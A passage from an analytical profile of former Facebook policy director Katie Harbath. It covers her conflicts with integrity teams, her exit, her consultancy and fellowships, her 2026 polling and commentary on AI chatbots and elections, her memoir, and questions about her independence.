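This was at the root of the dispute between the policy team and the integrity team, the researchers and engineers who measured harm to users and proposed fixes. The *Journal* reported that the policy team often rejected these proposals. According to internal documents the paper reviewed, integrity staff felt that the policy team put business and political concerns above the risks to users. A researcher who quit made a similar complaint on an internal message board, which BuzzFeed News quoted in *Joel Kaplan's Policy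 Team Sways Big Facebook Decisions Like Alex Jones Ban*: "Integrity teams are facing increasing barriers to building safeguards." The researcher wrote that good proposals were being dropped, often because of fears about how the public and "policy stakeholders" would respond.

Sahar Massachi, who had worked on integrity, told the *Journal* that "Katie was the face of the people who told us 'no'". He also called her "the honorable opposition" and later worked with her at the Integrity Institute, so he evidently didn't think she had acted in bad faith. The profile gives no example of a proposal that she personally turned down, so it is hard to judge how often she made the decision herself and how often she was passing on Kaplan's.

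Harbath disputes the idea that Facebook was simply trading safety for profit. She told the Wisconsin magazine that the conversations she was in "were about free expression versus preventing harm", which are much harder decisions. This is a good answer to the charge about money, because a rule that cuts the reach of false posts will also catch some true ones, and someone has to decide how many are acceptable. But it is less convincing on the charge about politics, because Harbath herself says that executives shaped policies partly to avoid attack, and such policies are not purely judgements about free expression.

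Facebook replied that it had spent billions of dollars and hired tens of thousands of people to prevent these harms, and its spokesman, Andy Stone, told the *Journal* that it had invested heavily in preparing for 2020. Facebook's *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (2021) shows the safety and security staff growing from 35,000 to more than 40,000. But hiring more people doesn't address the integrity staff's complaint that managers had overruled them.

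### Losing the elections work

Harbath lost most of her influence before the 2020 campaign was fully under way. The Wisconsin magazine reports that Facebook "removed" her from elections-related work in late 2019. In the *Journal*, she says a restructuring of her department took away much of her authority over election policy. Neither account gives the company's reason.

Her title stayed the same when her duties changed. On 7 November 2019, she and three other executives signed *Facebook Helps to Protect the 2020 US Elections* (Rosen, Harbath and colleagues, 2019), which listed her as "Public Policy Director, Global Elections". That could have been just before the restructuring. But the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Facebook's work to protect elections around the world*, a notice for a talk she seems to have given around November 2020, still lists her in the same post. The *Journal*'s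 description of her losing "much of her authority" therefore seems more accurate than a complete removal. She apparently continued to represent Facebook's election work in public while other people decided what that work would be.

Harbath proposed to spend her time heading off threats to the 2024 elections, when several large democracies were due to vote. Facebook rejected the plan. The company had started planning for the 2020 election two years early and had prepared for a contested result up to the inauguration, but she complained that daily crises left no time to do the same again. She also wanted platforms to draw a clearer line between news and paid political propaganda, because she expected political operatives to blur it.

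On 6 January 2021 Harbath watched on television as Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol. People contesting the election result had used Facebook and other platforms extensively to organise the rallies that led to the riot. She agreed with the company that it did not deserve sole blame, but thought "there should be more soul-searching" about whether it could have done more to prevent the violence and whether it had made politics more vitriolic. She had spent nearly all her adult life working for the Republican Party and Facebook, and she told the Wisconsin magazine that both suddenly looked "dramatically different" from when she had joined them.

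She resigned in March. She told the *Journal* that by then she believed social media would probably foster more political violence unless governments and platforms acted urgently, and that she no longer thought Zuckerberg and the company had the will to fix the core problems. She called 6 January "a key day in terms of deciding to leave", but she had already spent more than a year without much say over elections. If she could have no impact inside the company, she said, she needed to go somewhere "where I could actually do something".

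## Anchor Change, fellowships and public commentary since 2021

Harbath began preparing to leave Facebook in January 2020, soon after she lost the elections work and a year before the Capitol riot. In *How I Mapped Out My Post-Facebook Journey*, Harbath (2022) mentions charts, an eleven-page planning document and month-by-month decisions that ran until she launched Anchor Change in April 2021. This is broadly consistent with her calling 6 January a key day in her decision to leave. She probably had most of a plan by then and decided to act on it because of the riot.

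### The business

In its first month, Anchor Change was "a one-woman operation" offering "civic tech strategies", Harbath said in an interview for Campaigns & Elections' *Can Digital Strategists Exert More Pressure on the Tech Giants?* Platforms were considering changes to political advertising and targeting, and she wanted campaign professionals to form an association to argue their case, because otherwise the companies would hear only from members of Congress. She worried that the companies might decide politics was more trouble than it was worth.

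Harbath's range of clients seems to have widened over time. *Hit Refresh* (Conklin, 2022) describes a business that helped political and nonprofit clients understand social media platforms. In *Welcome to Anchor Change*, Harbath says she consults for "non-profits and tech companies", partly through the firm Duco Experts.

*Work With Me* lists Harbath's prices for 2026. For $7,500 a month, she offers an organisation's leaders a tailored monthly memo, a live session and a two-page note for their board. For $12,000 a month, she works as a "fractional advisor", with a weekly working session and help during a crisis. Both contracts run for at least six months, so the cheaper one costs at least $45,000. She also speaks at conferences, universities and companies.

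Harbath reported in *Anchor Change with Katie Harbath* that the newsletter had more than 10,000 subscribers in April 2026. Most weeks it carries her analysis and reading lists, and it has an accompanying podcast, *Impossible Tradeoffs*. Anchor Change now charges $50 a year for the full archive and for her advice on careers and consulting, although Harbath promises in her welcome message that the newsletter is free "and always will be".

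On 21 May 2026 she added the Briefing Network, a private group for people who work on technology and politics. Members get two memos a month, a live briefing and a discussion with one another. Membership costs $500 a month or $5,000 a year. Anchor Change's *Replay*, a webinar recording, came with an offer of 38 founding seats at $400 a month. She capped the group at 40 people, which would bring in $200,000 a year if every seat were filled at the annual price.

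### Fellowships, boards and Duco

Harbath also took on many affiliations. Most of her biographies are undated and repeat one another's wording, so they don't reliably show which posts she still holds.

Harbath's first two fellowships came within weeks of her leaving Facebook. In spring 2021 CITAP introduced her as a fellow of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank that develops policies both parties might accept, and as a nonresident fellow of the Atlantic Council. Her Atlantic Council fellowship is with its Digital Forensic Research Lab, which investigates online disinformation and influence campaigns. The council's page still listed her as a nonresident senior fellow in July 2026.

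By early 2022 she had joined the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit founded by former Facebook integrity workers, where she was the highest-ranking former Facebook executive. The institute was advising lawmakers in Washington and Europe, and co-founder Sahar Massachi said she brought political savvy and connections.

She also worked for the International Republican Institute (IRI), which, like the Atlantic Council, had been one of her partners at Facebook. Georgetown University's page on her fellowship lists her as IRI's director of technology and democracy, while R Street and the Knight First Amendment Institute list her as a senior advisor there. She may have held the two titles at different times. The Georgetown fellowship was for autumn 2022, when she led a discussion group called "Public Policy Solutions for the Internet's Role in Democracy".

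Her posts at the Bipartisan Policy Center, the Integrity Institute and IRI have probably ended, but the evidence is thin. A profile on me.sh describes her as a "past fellow" of all three but also lists her as still advising IRI.

Harbath became chief global affairs officer of Duco, which connects companies with outside specialists. *Katie Harbath (Board)*, a page from Georgetown's McCourt School of Public Policy, where she now sits on an advisory board, lists that job first. She was using both the Duco and Anchor Change titles in February 2026. Lawfare's biography from the same year lists only Anchor Change, which doesn't prove that she has left Duco.

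By 2021 she was on the boards of the National Conference on Citizenship, which promotes civic participation; the Center for Journalism Ethics at her old university; and Democracy Works, which runs TurboVote, the voter registration service Facebook used in 2018. The Georgetown page also lists R Street, a think tank that favours free markets. The Democracy Works seat matters most for her recent writing, and she confirmed in May 2026 that she still held it.

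### From guardrails to free speech

Harbath's early commentary was mostly about who should make the rules. She told Kreiss in 2021 that it was unfair to complain about the platforms' power, demand that they use it, and then give them no "guardrails", meaning laws or agreed norms about what they should decide and how. She also asked what due process people had when a platform removed their posts or accounts.

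She also thought the companies shouldn't judge themselves by growth alone. A few weeks earlier, Congress had held a hearing on algorithms, and two days later the companies had reported their earnings. Politicians were telling employees to slow down, while investors were telling them not to. "Silicon Valley hasn't had that conversation enough yet", she said.

Harbath gave her best-known judgement of social media in early 2022, in a *Wall Street Journal* profile that Fox Business reprinted. She said it had still done more good than harm in politics, but "maybe it's 52-48—and trending south". Nobody can measure that ratio, and it is best read as an expression of her mood, though a striking one for someone who had just left Facebook in disappointment. Nu Wexler, a former colleague, told the *Journal* that people know what to make of a whistleblower or a loyal spokesperson but perhaps not of Harbath.

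She also publicly presented the plan that Facebook had rejected. In *Future of Democracy*, the summary of a lecture for the Annenberg Public Policy Center, Harbath warned that the world was "not ready for the coming electoral tsunami". The United States, India, Indonesia, Taiwan, Mexico, Britain and the European Union were all due to vote in 2024. She argued that the platforms' choices about staff, policies and enforcement would determine whether democracy kept backsliding or began to recover. Her warning about the workload was sound, but she overstated the platforms' influence. Harbath herself had pointed out to Kreiss that Trump kept his hold on the Republican Party after the platforms removed him.

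Anchor Change followed up a guide to building election fact-checking coalitions with a podcast episode in which Claire Wardle and Daniel Bramatti described running such coalitions. They stressed the importance of trust between news organisations and platforms, and the difficulty of coordinating with technology companies during an election.

By February 2026 her views had changed. The notes to her interview on Talkin' Politics & Religion Without Killin' Each Other record "greater support for free speech" and a suggestion that community notes might work better than fact-checking. Ordinary users write and rate these short corrections, so no central body has to rule on what is true. Harbath also wanted people to argue less about what platforms remove and more about what their algorithms amplify. A platform can leave a post up without showing it to millions of people. The distinction is useful,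 but it doesn't end the old dispute between Facebook's policy and integrity teams, because someone still has to choose which posts to amplify.

### Two phrases, and what they have to do with AI

Harbath sums up her experience in two phrases. "Impossible tradeoffs" are decisions in which every option has real drawbacks but someone still has to choose. To "panic responsibly", a phrase that has its own merchandise store, is to take a risk seriously and think hard about it before a crisis, without freezing.

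The first is a fair description of much platform policy. People can also use it to excuse almost any decision, since good and bad decisions both have drawbacks. It also leaves out who gets to decide, a question she had raised in 2021.

The two phrases also conflict. Thinking ahead would have little point if consequences were always as unknowable as she considers those that led to Cambridge Analytica. Her advice about AI is more convincing when she assumes that some problems are foreseeable, as she mostly does in her 2026 election research.

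In Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, for example, Harbath describes the choices a chatbot company faces. It has to decide whether to answer questions about particular candidates, or about which of them best matches a voter's values. Refusing too often is paternalistic, but answering everything risks influencing the election result. The company also has to choose the chatbot's sources, and some of those choices are determined by contracts with publishers that nobody negotiated with elections in mind.

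Many chatbots search the web and use what they find to answer users' questions. Several large news organisations now block them over pay and copyright, which leaves more room for outlets that want chatbots to find them. Harbath cites an assessment by Forum AI, which had experts judge more than 12,500 responses from four leading chatbots. About 15 percent of all responses, and 35 percent of those on foreign policy, cited a foreign state-controlled outlet. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, cited China's *Global Times* when asked what form of government the United States has.

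She was less careful with Forum AI's main result. Forum AI found that about 90 percent of responses to questions about the midterms had a material flaw, which could be a factual error, a clear partisan lean or a citation to a state-controlled outlet. In her headline, she described this as "wrong 90% of the time", although the flawed responses could include correct answers with bad citations. A reader reasonably asked under her next article how exactly the tools were failing.

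Her other example was Scotland, where the think tank Demos asked AI services questions about three constituencies before the 2026 election. The services gave misinformation in response to 34 percent of the questions, including invented scandals and wrong election dates. Harbath guessed that the companies had not made Scotland a high enough priority, and that they would prepare for the American midterms first and then adapt that work for other countries. Facebook had also introduced its political ad archive in the United States before other countries.

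### The 2026 poll and survey

Harbath ran two polls that year with the Rainey Center, a public policy research organisation. The first, in February, surveyed 1,008 registered voters. *New Polling* (Harbath, 2026) reports that 81 percent wanted candidates to have a plan for AI, but that voters also distrusted government contracts for AI.

The second poll surveyed 1,010 likely voters from 15 to 18 May. Only 9 percent had used AI tools to learn about politics or make a decision as a voter. Among those who had used the tools for political information or might do so, 44 percent would ask for summaries of news or political topics and 43 percent would check claims. More voters accepted campaigns using AI to analyse voter data (43 percent) than to target people with personalised messages (26 percent). Harbath, who had spent years at the Republican Senate committee, noted that campaigns analyse voter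 data largely to target people with such messages.

She also found that 59 percent of those who already used AI for political information trusted the answers, and called this "a pattern worth watching". If these are the same 9 percent, there were about 90 of them, so the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower.

Harbath conducted the survey of campaign professionals with three other newsletter authors, Eric Wilson, Kyle Tharp and Amanda Elliott, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI*. Sixty-eight people answered online in May. Anchor Change reported that 87 percent used AI at least several times a week, mostly for research, following the news and drafting. Only 22 percent used it to target voters. A third had no AI policy, and 12 percent of those who used AI for material that voters see always disclosed it.

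Voters want more than that. In the Rainey Center poll, 78 percent called disclosure of AI-generated content very or somewhat important. A separate poll of 1,000 people in the same month, Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), found that 73.7 percent favoured making campaigns disclose AI use every time. The questions differ, but the gap between voters and campaigns is too wide for that to explain it.

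The party comparisons are shakier. Anchor Change's *The partisan divide in campaign AI use* sums them up as Republicans generating content and Democrats governing it. The published percentages imply about 31 Republicans and 28 Democrats, so it helps to turn them back into people:

| | Republicans (about 31) | Democrats (about 28) |
|---|---|---|
| Generate images, video or audio with AI | 61% (19 people) | 25% (7) |
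| Have a formal AI policy | 10% (3) | 32% (9) |
| Have no AI policy | 52% (16) | 21% (6) |
| Very or somewhat worried about voter backlash | 52% (16) | 61% (17) |

The difference in generating images is large even for a sample this small. Harbath also argued that the more worried campaigns had made more rules, but her evidence is the last row, where the parties differ by one person. The respondents chose to answer a survey about AI run by newsletter writers, so they probably use AI more than campaign staff in general.

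Harbath thinks a label saying that a campaign used AI is about as informative to voters as one saying "computers were involved". She recommends that each campaign publish a policy on what it uses AI for and what a human checks, and disclose more the closer AI gets to a voter. A chatbot would have to identify itself, but an email that AI had only shortened probably would not need a label. She advises campaigns to address the voter file first, because consumer versions of AI tools often train on what people type into them and enterprise versions do not.

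The idea resembles the lesson she drew from the free-form "paid for by" line on Facebook's political ads. She also wants the AI companies to explain themselves, including how they choose sources and what they get wrong about elections in small countries. She wrote that what they publish now is "insufficient".

### *Disrupting Politics*

Harbath's 286-page memoir, *Disrupting Politics*, came out on 6 October 2026. In *How "Disrupting Politics" Got Its Name and Its Cover* (2026), Harbath says she considered calling it *Anchor Change* and then *Campaigning for Likes*, until someone told her the second title sounded as if she had been doing the campaigning. She used AI while writing to organise her thoughts and catch repeated phrases, but says she kept human work at the centre.

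Indigo River Publishing recommends Harbath's book to readers of *Careless People*, Sarah Wynn-Williams's memoir of her time at Facebook. Yoel Roth, Twitter's former head of trust and safety, praises Harbath for not dividing people into "heroes and villains". He also credits her with coordinating work on "hundreds of countries' elections", though there are only about 200 countries. The pollster Kristen Soltis Anderson sees lessons in the book for AI. The publisher uses both comments to promote the book, so they are weak evidence of how independent critics will judge it.

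Hendrix told Harbath that he did not necessarily agree with everything she had done or with her book's conclusion. He worried about the concentration of power in the industry and about some of its executives' decisions. Her defence, which rested on how complicated things look from inside, "didn't quite sit right" with him, but he thought she was honestly questioning her own motives.

Harbath accepted his description of their differences. She again answered that decisions look different years later, and she applied this to the people building AI, who are also acting on the best information they have. She is right, and this is a good reason to be modest about judging individuals, but it doesn't answer Hendrix's objection about power. If nobody can foresee the results of such decisions, that is also a reason not to leave them to a few companies.

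### Paid work and independence

Harbath describes her newsletter as a place to write "without a company line to protect". She used that freedom in 2022 to criticise Facebook's leadership by name, and in 2026 to publicise Forum AI's poor marks for the chatbots in harsher terms than the findings supported.

But Harbath's consulting clients include technology companies. *Work With Me* quotes an unnamed executive at a "Magnificent 7" company, who says her work informed decisions about both products and policy. The Magnificent 7 are Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Tesla, Google's parent Alphabet and Facebook's parent Meta, and she writes about several of them. At list prices, one six-month contract as a fractional advisor brings in $72,000, as much as 1,440 annual newsletter subscriptions. She therefore has more financial reason to keep a client's goodwill than a subscriber's, though none of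 this shows that a client has changed anything she published.

Harbath also uses her client work as a selling point to readers. In January 2026 she advertised a paid briefing as a summary of what she was seeing "across clients, platforms" and elsewhere. Her access to them may well improve her analysis, but it also gives her a reason to keep that access.

She does disclose specific ties. The newsletter has a "Disclosure" page, and her May articles mention that she is one of Forum AI's experts and sits on the board of Democracy Works. The board seat matters because OpenAI and Anthropic both use Democracy Works to direct people to voting information. She praised those arrangements as "the right kinds of sourcing decisions" and wrote that neither company was "shrugging at the problem".

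She was less consistent about disclosing her role at the Rainey Center. In March she told readers that she was on its advisory board, but she didn't repeat this when she presented the May poll. The same newsletter carried sponsored content for a Rainey Center event on data centres and energy, whose speakers included the head of NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies. Harbath had secured five half-price corporate places for her readers.
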